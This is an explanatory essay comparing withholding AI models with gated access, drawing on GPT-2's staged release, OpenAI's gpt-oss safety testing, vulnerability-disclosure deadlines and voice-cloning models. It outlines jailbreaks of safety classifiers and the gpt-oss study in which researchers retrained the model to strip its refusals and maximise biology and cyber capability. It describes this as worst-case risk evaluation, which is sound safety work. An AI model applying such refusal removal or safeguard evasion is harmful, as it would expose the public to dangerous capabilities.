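# Withholding AI models from release as a temporary brake on dangerous capabilities, compared with gating access

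## What withholding and gating mean, and how a delay could reduce harm

An AI model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training on large amounts of data. Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model, so the developer has to decide who gets the file, who may use the model without getting the file, and who gets neither. Developers sometimes withhold a finished model from the public because they judge that people could do serious harm with it. OpenAI did this with the text generator GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic did it in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Alternatively, developers can gate access by letting the public use a model under restrictions. Both approaches aim to slow the spread of a dangerous capability, but they differ in their drawbacks, how long they work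 and whom they slow down.

### Degrees of release

Withholding means that a developer has a working model and gives outsiders no access to it, or gives access only to a small invited group. Gated access means that the developer runs the model on its own or a partner's servers and limits who may use it or what it will answer. Between total secrecy and a free download there are five main options:

| Option | Who can use the model | Can the developer reverse it? |
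|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | Yes |
| Invited group | A few chosen partners | Yes, if the model stays on servers the developer controls |
| Hosted access with safeguards | The public or paying customers, within limits | Yes: the developer can tighten the limits or switch the service off |
| Trusted access | Vetted users, who get the model with some safeguards removed | Yes, user by user |
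| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the file | No |

The first two rows are withholding and the next two are gating. Trusted access is hard to place in the order because it admits fewer people than an ordinary hosted service but lets them do more. For example, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program loosens the safeguards on Claude models for security professionals doing defensive work.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) uses a finer scale, sorting systems from 2018 to 2022 into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. One level is staged release, in which a developer releases a model in steps, by size, audience or function, and pauses between steps to watch for harm. Solaiman found that openness was the trend until GPT-2, and that large companies have since moved towards keeping their systems closed.

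The case for gating draws most on Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022), which treats a model as both information that people can copy and alter and a tool that people can use without owning a copy. A developer who shares only information must give users either too little to run the model at all or enough to do anything with it. For example, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could get no text from it unless they found replacement code online, which gave them unrestricted use of the model.

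Hosting a model lets people use it without getting a copy. The developer can then apply what Shevlane calls use controls, which govern who may use the model and for what. A second set of controls stops users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the first. Use controls currently include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and adding a safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks or reroutes the dangerous ones. Jailbreaks are techniques for getting around these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of behaviour at once. A developer who discovers one can change the safeguards on a hosted model the same day, but can't change them on copies running on other people's machines.

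Reversibility has limits even for hosted models. Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 with hosted access only, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Solaiman also warns that gating a download is unreliable, since approved users can pass the file on. Switching off a hosted model does not take back what users have already obtained from it, such as a working attack on a piece of software or a large collection of answers.

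### What a release decision leaves running

Withholding a model from release stops only the public from using it. The developer can still use the model and develop further ones. The word "withholding" can suggest that the developer has shut the model down, which is usually not the case.

A developer can make considerable use of a model it withholds from the public. OpenAI's researchers have used an unreleased precursor of its o3 model to generate training examples for another model. Anthropic used an early snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview to search open-source software for flaws. If the danger is that outsiders will misuse a model, this internal use may do some good and no harm. Withholding slows the spread of a capability, but it does little about dangers that come from the model's own behaviour or from the speed at which it helps its developer build a stronger successor, because the developer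 can keep using the model and developing the capability further.

### Time to test: the gpt-oss postponement

Developers' published safety frameworks set thresholds at which they must add safeguards or hold a model back. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) points out that these frameworks settle whether to deploy a model but not when. A delay helps only if someone uses the time well. The developer can test the model or build safeguards for it, while others can repair the systems that attackers would use it against or prepare institutions for its release.

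OpenAI's gpt-oss models are an example of a release delayed for testing. OpenAI announced in March 2025 that it would publish an open-weight model, its first since GPT-2. According to ActuIA, the company postponed the launch in June for technical reasons. In mid-July, a few days before the new launch date, chief executive Sam Altman postponed it again, this time for safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," Altman wrote, as quoted in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. He gave no new date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI published its test results on 5 August, about three weeks after the planned launch week.

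The tests dealt with a problem peculiar to open weights. A developer can measure how often its published model refuses dangerous requests, but an attacker is free to retrain the model first. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore played the attacker themselves, using OpenAI's own training tools. Their imagined adversary had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They worked in two steps:

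- They removed the refusals. Using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the behaviour the trainer wants, they rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability.
- They then tried to make it as dangerous as possible. For biology they trained it with a web browser and expert material, including laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors for it to find. For cybersecurity they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string.

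OpenAI's threshold for withholding gpt-oss was a capability level it calls "High", which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a model it had already released as a hosted service and rated below High. On OpenAI's four biology tests, gpt-oss beat o3 on one, by a single point, and lost on the other three. On four more tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3. The cybersecurity training barely improved its performance, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this hostile training did not bring the model to High in either field.

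Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, open models that anyone could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them scored at or near gpt-oss's level. The other models did not get the same hostile training, so the comparison may understate what attackers could already do with them.

The design is a real advance on counting refusals, but its results are limited by small training sets and a cybersecurity set that contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company asked outsiders to review the method rather than repeat the experiments because few organisations have the equipment to repeat them. One reviewer, the AI evaluation group METR (2025), could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business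 days, and it did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations.

The recommendation that OpenAI only partly met matters most for withholding. METR asked what results would have put the model at High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it did not share them. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold, since it already beat the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations. So a result "below o3" was not obviously well below the threshold, and nobody outside the company could check how far below it was.

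A delay for testing is useful because a bad result might change the release decision, but the delay does not by itself make the model safer. Outsiders can judge how likely such a change is only if they know which result would have counted as bad.

### Time for safeguards

The same experiments suggest that time spent on safeguards yields very uneven benefits. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to refuse harmful requests, and its own researchers then removed the refusals with further training. OpenAI had also roughly halved several biology-related datasets before training the model. Wallace and colleagues compared the resulting model with o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without this reduction, and found no visible loss of biological skill.

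The developer of a hosted model controls its safeguards and can keep improving them, so a classifier built during a few months' delay can protect against misuse for as long as the service runs. If the weights are released openly, safeguards built in that time protect mainly against people who cannot or will not retrain the model. Some misuse comes from such people, so default refusals still have some value. But delaying release to build safeguards makes most sense as preparation for gated access.

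### Time to repair: vulnerabilities and the 90-day custom

The most developed argument for delay comes from computer security. A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an attacker make the software do something its makers did not intend, such as hand over private data or control of the machine. An exploit is a working method, usually code, for using the flaw. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability attackers can use before the maker has a patch.

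Attackers have less to do than defenders, so a defender without a head start tends to finish later. In Landolt and colleagues' comparison, an attacker finds the flaw, writes an exploit and strikes, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, check that it doesn't break anything else, ship it, and wait for users to install it. The patch also gives attackers another way to find the flaw, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program.

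Security researchers give defenders that head start through coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes the details only after a deadline. The deadline has to give the maker time to write a patch while still pressing it to hurry. Ninety days became the usual figure, largely through Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability hunters. In 2021 the team moved to a "90+30" rule (Willis, 2021). If the maker shipped a patch within 90 days, Project Zero would wait another 30 before publishing technical details, so that users had time to install the patch. Willis (2025) described the remaining weak point as the "patch gap", the time between the release of a fix and its arrival on users' devices.

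According to Landolt and colleagues, the custom works only if attackers don't already know of the flaw, the maker patches it before someone else rediscovers it, and working backwards from the patch to an exploit takes long enough for most users to update.

In 2026 all three failed. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, reported a serious flaw in an online store and learned that ten others had reported it in the previous six weeks. Anand also used a language model to turn published patches for React, a widely used web framework, into a working exploit in half an hour. Another researcher agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw nicknamed Dirty Frag secret for five days, but within hours third parties who had independently found the same class of flaw published it. These are anecdotes, but the organisations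 that set the custom have drawn the same conclusion from their own cases.

In November 2026, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero was dropping the extra 30 days immediately. It will cut the deadline itself to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. Three days after that announcement, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set deadlines of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, applying to flaws Anthropic reports from January 2027. Anthropic's reason is that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another.

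Silvanovich and Anthropic disagree about whether to keep withholding details of a flaw after it is patched. Silvanovich assumes that attackers can exploit a flaw almost as soon as its patch appears, and thinks further silence gives a false sense of security. Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a patch before giving full technical details. If Anand's half hour is typical, Silvanovich has the stronger argument, because the silence then holds back only attackers who don't examine the patch.

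None of this makes repair quick. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities found by its models to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects, and it knew of patches for 629 of them, or about one in eight. Many of the reports may be recent, and Anthropic treats patches as a lagging indicator. Even so, AI has sped up discovery far more than repair.

Withholding a model from release while lending it to defenders works like disclosing a flaw to them early, except that they get a head start with the tool that finds flaws rather than on a single flaw. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) calls this period a defender-first window. The chosen defenders gain a real head start only if they have protections in place before attackers obtain an equivalent tool and before the public release. Judging by Anthropic's figures, this condition is hard to meet.

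### Time to prepare institutions

Software makers can't do some of the preparation themselves. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) includes the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway, who calls on governments, software vendors, infrastructure operators and emergency services to coordinate large-scale patching while a "rapidly narrowing window" remains open. Hathaway is particularly concerned about old, unsupported systems that will never be patched. Replacing them requires budgets and procurement, so a delay of weeks would help little.

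A short delay can at least alert the right people. The Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the US Treasury were among the bodies following the flaws found with Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. It is much harder to establish whether such attention leads to repaired systems than whether a patch has shipped.

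### What attackers could use anyway

All four uses of delay run against the same clock. The delay is over, for a given attacker, when that attacker gets hold of a substitute: another model or tool that provides roughly the capability the developer is holding back. Commey lists the routes:

- Another developer builds an equivalent model independently.
- Someone steals the weights, or an insider or partner leaks them.
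- Someone distils the model, which means training another model on its outputs to copy its abilities.
- Someone buys access through an intermediary who has an account.
- A competitor, perhaps in another country, releases a comparable model.

Of the routes on this list, distillation and resold access both require someone outside the developer to have an account. Withholding the model from everyone outside closes both routes, while offering it to the public behind a filter leaves them partly open. A model on a server can be stolen under either policy, and neither policy controls what other developers build and release. If rivals are close behind, the extra protection from full withholding ends early, because their own releases are then the fastest route and withholding doesn't block them.

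For the same reason, the danger of a release depends on how much it adds to what attackers could do anyway, not just on how dangerous the model is. Commey credits Kapoor and colleagues with the principle that one must measure an open model's risk against its substitutes, and OpenAI applied it when it compared gpt-oss with the downloadable Chinese models. If attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere, holding one back delays only the developer's own customers, some of whom are defenders.

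A substitute has to be adequate for the task in question. Commey's example is a model that matches another at discovering vulnerabilities but cannot carry out an intrusion on its own or help deploy patches. Attackers also differ in their access to substitutes. An intelligence agency or organised criminal group may have several ways to get one, while an opportunist with little money or skill may have none until someone makes the model easy to obtain. The same release can therefore add a great deal to the opportunist's abilities and almost nothing to those of better-resourced attackers.

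Wallace and colleagues also raise a deeper objection to the yardstick, one that applies to their own method. If each developer checks only that its new open model is no more than slightly ahead of the last one, every release passes, but the series can still climb to a dangerous level even though no single step looks like the moment to stop. They conclude that developers have to weigh absolute risk as well. A rival's model is good evidence that withholding will achieve little, but it does not show that the capability both models share is safe to have in circulation.

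## GPT-2 in 2019: a nine-month staged release that others replicated

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, GPT-2 could continue in coherent English for a page or more, though a good sample took a few tries and the model sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible misuses, including fake news articles, impersonation and automated spam. The company therefore published a paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), no major research organisation was known to have kept AI work secret on safety grounds before.

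OpenAI did not expect the secrecy to last, and acknowledged in its announcement that other researchers could reproduce and publish the model. It hoped to limit which organisations might do so first, and to give the field time to discuss how to handle such systems. In February it promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May it adopted staged release and began sharing the larger versions privately with partners.

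| Month in 2019 | Largest version released | Share of full size | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Six-month report and a model-sharing agreement |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A detector for GPT-2's text |

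OpenAI first gave the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and some accounts still use those figures. It released every version as open weights.

### What OpenAI and its partners learned

By August OpenAI had four research partners with access to the full model. Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin examined whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after fine-tuning (further training on specialised material). OpenAI also wrote and published a non-commercial legal agreement that other developers could use to share unreleased models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman and colleagues, 2019) is the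 company's full account of the partnerships and the staged release.

The Cornell work grew into three experiments, which Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) published in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*. Brundage worked at OpenAI. In the first experiment, people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, read either a New York Times story about North Korea or a version GPT-2 had written from a prompt of a sentence or two. In the first round, 125 people read each version. The second experiment tested whether readers' party loyalties affected what they believed, and the third compared model sizes.

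OpenAI quoted an early result in August: 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had generated and selected the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure describes GPT-2 working with a human editor. In November OpenAI gave credibility scores out of ten for three sizes: 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. It treated the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the full model. By the same measure, though, the 774-million version, released in August, already had about three-quarters of the full model's gain over the 355-million version. In the post announcing that August release, OpenAI said the research made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

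A year after the final release, Kreps and colleagues reported that people were largely unable to tell GPT-2's text from human writing, but that reading it did little to change their views on policy. The second finding is more useful than the credibility scores for judging how dangerous GPT-2 was as a propaganda tool, because a reader can believe an article is genuine without being persuaded by it.

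The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist Islamist, Marxist and anarchist material, and the resulting models could write propaganda for each ideology. Automatic detectors had low accuracy on this text, although they could give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that it was machine-generated. The experiment showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 if they had the weights, but not whether they would gain much over writing their own material.

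OpenAI built its own detector by training RoBERTa, an existing language model, to tell GPT-2's output from the web pages in GPT-2's training data. The detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. OpenAI had written in August that a usable system probably needed 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy, because most text online is written by people and even a small error rate would produce many false alarms. If one article in a hundred were synthetic, and a detector were right 95% of the time on both kinds, then among 10,000 articles it would catch 95 of the 100 synthetic ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 human-written ones. About five in six of its alarms would be false. OpenAI accepted that its detector was too weak to use alone, and that publishing it would help some people evade it.

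The company also watched for misuse. By November it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found "no strong evidence of misuse". It added that it could not know of every threat.

*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) summarises a case study by a researcher named Newman, who argued that staged release delays good uses along with bad ones. Newman gave the example of a doctor at Imperial College London who adapted GPT-2 to write scientific abstracts within 24 hours, and could have done so months earlier had the full model been available. Newman also thought that partial release made it harder for independent researchers to evaluate GPT-2.

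### How others caught up

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, founder of the AI company fast.ai, estimated the cost of copying GPT-2 in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). OpenAI's previous model had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so Howard assumed 80 processors for a month, which would cost roughly $50,000 at Amazon's rental prices, or perhaps double with trial and error. He expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months.

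The estimate was good. In a January 2026 passage quoted by Willison, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put the cost of OpenAI's own training run at about $43,000.

Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, made one of the first public attempts to replicate GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), Leahy reported putting about 200 hours and €600–800 into it, mostly in April and May. Google lent Leahy its specialised AI chips, which would have been the main expense, for free through a research programme. Leahy had to guess at details OpenAI had not published, including parts of the training schedule. Leahy planned to release the result on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to.

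People did, and Leahy kept the model back. It was also much worse than GPT-2. With OpenAI's help, Leahy compared the two on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. On three standard tests, GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, while the copy scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. In an *Addendum* (2019), Leahy judged the copy no more dangerous at generating text than the smallest GPT-2, which was already public. Leahy had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, so the missing details and lack of experience must have provided some protection. Leahy thought the faults would be easy to fix.

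Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, succeeded a few months later, also with no previous experience with language models. They began with the published code of Grover, a similar text generator from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and changed its training objective to match GPT-2's. They kept most of Grover's settings, which spared them much of the guesswork that had hindered Leahy.

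They then had to rebuild the training data. OpenAI had kept its dataset secret but had explained that it collected pages by following links that Reddit users had upvoted at least three times. Gokaslan and Cohen gathered similar links from a public archive of Reddit and extracted the text. They removed Wikipedia pages, text in other languages, near-duplicates and very short documents. Google again provided the cloud computing for the training run, worth about $50,000.

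Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues released the weights of their GPT-2 replication in late August 2019, shortly after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter version. They reported in *OpenGPT-2* that its perplexities were similar to the original's on most datasets. Their dataset stayed in use longer than the model. People were still downloading it close to 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students*.

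Gokaslan and Cohen justified publishing by arguing that withholding GPT-2 was futile, since if two newcomers could copy it, so could many others. They also argued that large language models were the best available tools for detecting text from such models. Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

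Much detection research could go ahead without GPT-2's weights, which weakens the argument about detection. OpenAI built its detector from a different model and trained it on samples of GPT-2's output, and it had been publishing such samples since May, about 250,000 for each combination of model and settings. Researchers did need the weights to study fine-tuned versions, which were harder to detect, and before August only OpenAI's partners could do that with the full model.

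The argument that withholding was futile is stronger, but it leaves out how other developers behaved. In its August report OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had released a full-size version at that point. The start-up Hugging Face had decided against publishing one, the team behind Grover was holding back its larger models, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs had released only a small version of its own text generator. So several groups could have ended the delay and chose not to. Their cooperation kept a full-size version from the public for about six months, until two students who disagreed released one.

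*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposes that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than treat the likelihood that someone else will publish as a reason to publish themselves. Otherwise each group can point to the others, and predicting that secrecy will fail helps make it fail. The rule makes sense for a field deciding on its norms, but a single developer estimating how long a delay will last still has to consider who else is likely to publish.

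From late August, OpenAI was withholding a model when anyone could download a near-equivalent. Nvidia had also trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of GPT-2. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August. It said it had kept to its schedule to give the community a test case of a complete staged release, so by its own account the last two months or so of withholding served mainly to demonstrate the process.

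### The charge of a publicity stunt

Many AI researchers reacted badly to the original announcement. François Chollet, creator of the Keras programming library, was among those who called it fearmongering and a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat's *AI Weekly*. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* noted that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, which produced a rush of alarming stories on the same day, though the article called such briefings standard practice. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called one headline about an AI "too dangerous to release" overwrought.

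Other critics doubted that withholding would work, however dangerous the model was. Sam Bowman of New York University told Axios that withholding slowed research "without actually having a real long-term safety impact". Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at Nvidia, thought the risks were still far off. She also argued that the policy would hurt students and academics with few resources while doing little to stop malicious groups from building their own copy.

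Critics can easily slide between these objections. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his team later published a language model in full, he argued that the models were dangerous and that researchers needed open access to guard against them. Shevlane and Dafoe trace this second argument to computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps defenders, and they doubt that it applies to AI.

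OpenAI's defenders thought the field needed to start somewhere. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* responded to a common comparison with Photoshop by arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, said the designers of Facebook and Twitter had not considered what their products might do to democracy. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that developers would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release had not been very useful for a model so easy to copy, but that it might set a precedent.

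The record fits a rehearsal better than a publicity stunt. OpenAI recruited outside researchers, drafted a sharing agreement and spent nine months reporting on its own decision, none of which it needed to do just to get headlines. But the publicity did work against the delay, and a developer seeking the longest possible delay would have said much less. Howard observed that the hard part of a new technology is often showing that it can be done, and OpenAI had shown this publicly and published a paper on the method.

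The absence of known misuse could mean that the delay helped by giving people time to prepare for a dangerous model, or that GPT-2 was never much use to criminals or propagandists. By the end of August, anyone could download OpenGPT-2 or OpenAI's own 774-million-parameter version, which readers found almost as credible as the full model, yet OpenAI still reported no strong evidence of misuse in November. This and the finding that GPT-2's articles hardly changed readers' views suggest that the model was fairly harmless. The evidence is not conclusive, because the period was short, OpenAI could not see private use, and a study of political opinions is a poor guide to spam.

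Even if GPT-2 was harmless, holding it back may have been reasonable at the time. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI said in February that the company was being cautious because it was not highly confident that good uses would outweigh bad ones. The main drawbacks were some lost research and some ill will.

### How far the lesson carries to stronger models

GPT-2 was unusually easy to copy. Karpathy estimated in January 2026 that training a model of its quality now took three hours and about $73, and that the cost had fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year. At that rate the price would only have halved during the nine months of OpenAI's release, so falling prices did not shorten the delay. The model was affordable from the start to anyone with a modest grant and a copy of the paper. If a model costs thousands of times as much to train and its developer publishes little about the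 method, students cannot reproduce it. The length of the delay then depends on how quickly a few well-funded competitors catch up, which the GPT-2 case does not show.

The value of a delay also depends on what defenders can do in that time. Gokaslan criticised OpenAI for delaying longer than the month or so common in software disclosure. But that custom relies on patches, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, and there was no patch for convincing fake text. The available defences were imperfect detectors and more sceptical readers, and neither defence was close to complete in November. Software makers can patch the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview finds, so defenders could achieve much more in the same nine months.

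Staged release by size has a further weakness for stronger models. OpenAI could learn about the full GPT-2 from its smaller versions because they did the same things slightly less well. If a dangerous ability appears only in the largest model, months of watching people use the smaller ones will not reveal it.

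## Voice cloning: models held back while competitors sold the same ability

A voice-cloning model uses a recording of a person to read any text aloud in that person's voice. Meta and OpenAI each built one and held it back for much longer than OpenAI had held back GPT-2. Meta announced Voicebox in June 2023 and has kept it private. OpenAI previewed Voice Engine in March 2024 and still offers cloning only to customers it approves. Meanwhile, other companies sold voice cloning to almost anyone who signed up.

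### Voicebox

*Voicebox* (Le, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained the model to fill gaps in speech. Meta used audiobook recordings, 60,000 hours in English for one version and 50,000 hours in six languages for another. It hid part of each recording, and the model had to reconstruct that part from the surrounding sound and the transcript. Such a model can also clone a voice by treating a new text as the missing part of an existing recording. According to Meta, a two-second sample was enough. The main component had 330 million parameters, less than a quarter of GPT-2's size.

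Listeners scored how closely each clip matched the original speaker, on a scale from 1 to 5. Real recordings of the speaker averaged 4.01, Voicebox 3.71 and an earlier model called YourTTS 3.19. The researchers could not include VALL-E, the most similar existing model, because its developers had not made it available either. They did not test any commercial services, so the scores don't show how Voicebox compared with what people could buy.

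Meta said it was keeping the model and code private "because of the potential risks of misuse". The Independent pointed out that Meta named no specific harms. Meta still published the paper, which included the model's design and training settings. On the day of the announcement, Speechify, which sells text-to-speech software, posted *Meta-voicebox* (2023), a public attempt to rebuild the model, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Speechify stopped updating the project after three days, and there is no evidence that the rebuilt model ever worked.

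Meta also offered a detector as protection, calling it "highly effective". The detector distinguished Voicebox's speech from original recordings every time, but the researchers thought it did so mostly by detecting traces of the vocoder, the program that turns the model's output into sound. When they ran the real recordings through the same vocoder, accuracy fell to 91% for clips that Voicebox had almost entirely generated and to 70% for clips in which it had replaced about a third of the speech. A forger who used a different vocoder might therefore escape detection.

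In November 2025 Meta's announcement still described Voicebox as unavailable, and there has been no sign of a release since.

### Voice Engine

OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) introduced the model, which could clone a voice from a 15-second sample. The company had planned to offer it to up to 100 developers but cut the number to about 10 after hearing from policymakers, educators and others, according to The Japan Times (2024). OpenAI said the risks of imitating people's voices were "especially top of mind in an election year".

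The partners had to obtain each speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. They could not let their own users create voices. OpenAI embedded a watermark in the audio so that it could trace clips to Voice Engine, and it monitored how partners used the model. In one trial, doctors at a Rhode Island health system restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, using audio from a video recorded for a school project.

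OpenAI was withholding only one function of Voice Engine, the ability to clone a voice from a sample supplied by the customer. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the model had powered ChatGPT's spoken replies since September 2023. Since that November, developers had been able to buy speech from it in six preset voices, each based on a 15-second recording by a professional actor. OpenAI could offer the preset voices while blocking customers' own samples because it hosted the model.

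BGR reported that OpenAI had still not released Voice Engine more than a year after the preview. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) then announced "broader access" to Custom Voices, an OpenAI service that clones voices for "eligible customers". As of October 2026, customers still had to apply through the sales team. OpenAI required a recording of the speaker reading a fixed consent sentence and a sample in the same voice, and it limited each organisation to 20 cloned voices. OpenAI's guide to the service does not name Voice Engine, so the service may use a newer model. Either way, OpenAI had moved from withholding voice cloning in 2024 to gating access to it.

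### What anyone could buy or download

When OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, several start-ups already sold voice cloning, some of them to the general public, according to Value the Markets' *OpenAI reveals Voice Engine, but won't yet publicly release the risky AI*. People could also run cloning software on their own computers. In November 2023, the start-up Coqui had published the weights of XTTS-v2, which can clone a voice from about six seconds of audio.

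Two months after the preview, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024) tested how good these substitutes were. The researchers tried to use the six publicly available cloning tools with the most web traffic to fake recordings of eight politicians, each making five false statements, such as that a bomb threat had closed polling stations. They judged 193 of the 240 recordings (80%) convincing. All six tools let users make a short clip for free, according to Global News.

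The market kept growing. In 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was offering voice clones made from a recording of up to two minutes. Speechify's $19-a-month plan included cloning from as little as five seconds of audio. OpenAI's caution did not delay anyone who wanted to imitate a voice in these years. Voicebox may have been better than anything on sale in mid-2023, but any such advantage made little practical difference a year later.

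### What the fraud figures can prove

Official American fraud figures do not separate voice-cloning scams from other scams. Consumer Reports' *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025) puts losses to all imposter scams at nearly $3 billion in 2023. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) puts them at $3.5 billion in 2025, based on Federal Trade Commission data. It also cites FBI figures showing that losses to people posing as government officials rose from $394 million to almost $798 million between 2023 and 2025.

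These totals include emails, text messages and calls in the scammer's own voice. The doubling in government impersonation is particularly weak evidence about cloning, since victims rarely know what a tax official sounds like. The Center for Countering Digital Hate cites a 697% rise in voice-related incidents in an OECD database in the year to March 2024. But that count includes political fakes as well as fraud, and greater press attention could explain part of the rise.

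Individual cases show that criminals use cloned voices. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Brookman, 2025), testimony to the US Senate on behalf of Consumer Reports, describes parents who heard what sounded like their panicked child. In 2019, four years before Meta announced Voicebox, the managing director of a British energy company sent $240,000 to Hungary after a call that imitated the boss's voice.

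This evidence does not show whether Meta or OpenAI prevented any fraud by holding back. That depends on how many more frauds each company's model would have made possible in a market that already offered cloning, which even a perfect count of cloning scams would not reveal. The figures do show that losses to imposters kept growing while both companies held back.

### Reasons to withhold anyway

A developer might withhold a model that has substitutes because it may be better than they are. But scammers who imitate a relative's voice over the phone seem to need only adequate quality. Brookman notes that they attempted rough approximations of a young relative's voice well before cloning tools could do it for them, and a grandparent who hears a frightened voice on the phone is not comparing recordings. Cheap tools were good enough for this kind of fraud by 2024.

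The quality of a cloned voice matters more when someone will examine the recording closely or when the voice has to fool software. Some banks identify customers by voice, and OpenAI urged them to stop. Holding back the best model could give banks some time to do so, but only until a commercial service could fool the same software.

Withholding a model might also encourage other developers to withhold theirs. In 2019 several groups that had replicated GPT-2 kept their copies private, which prolonged OpenAI's delay by months. But the voice-cloning companies already had paying customers when OpenAI asked for caution, and there is no sign that any of them withdrew a product in response.

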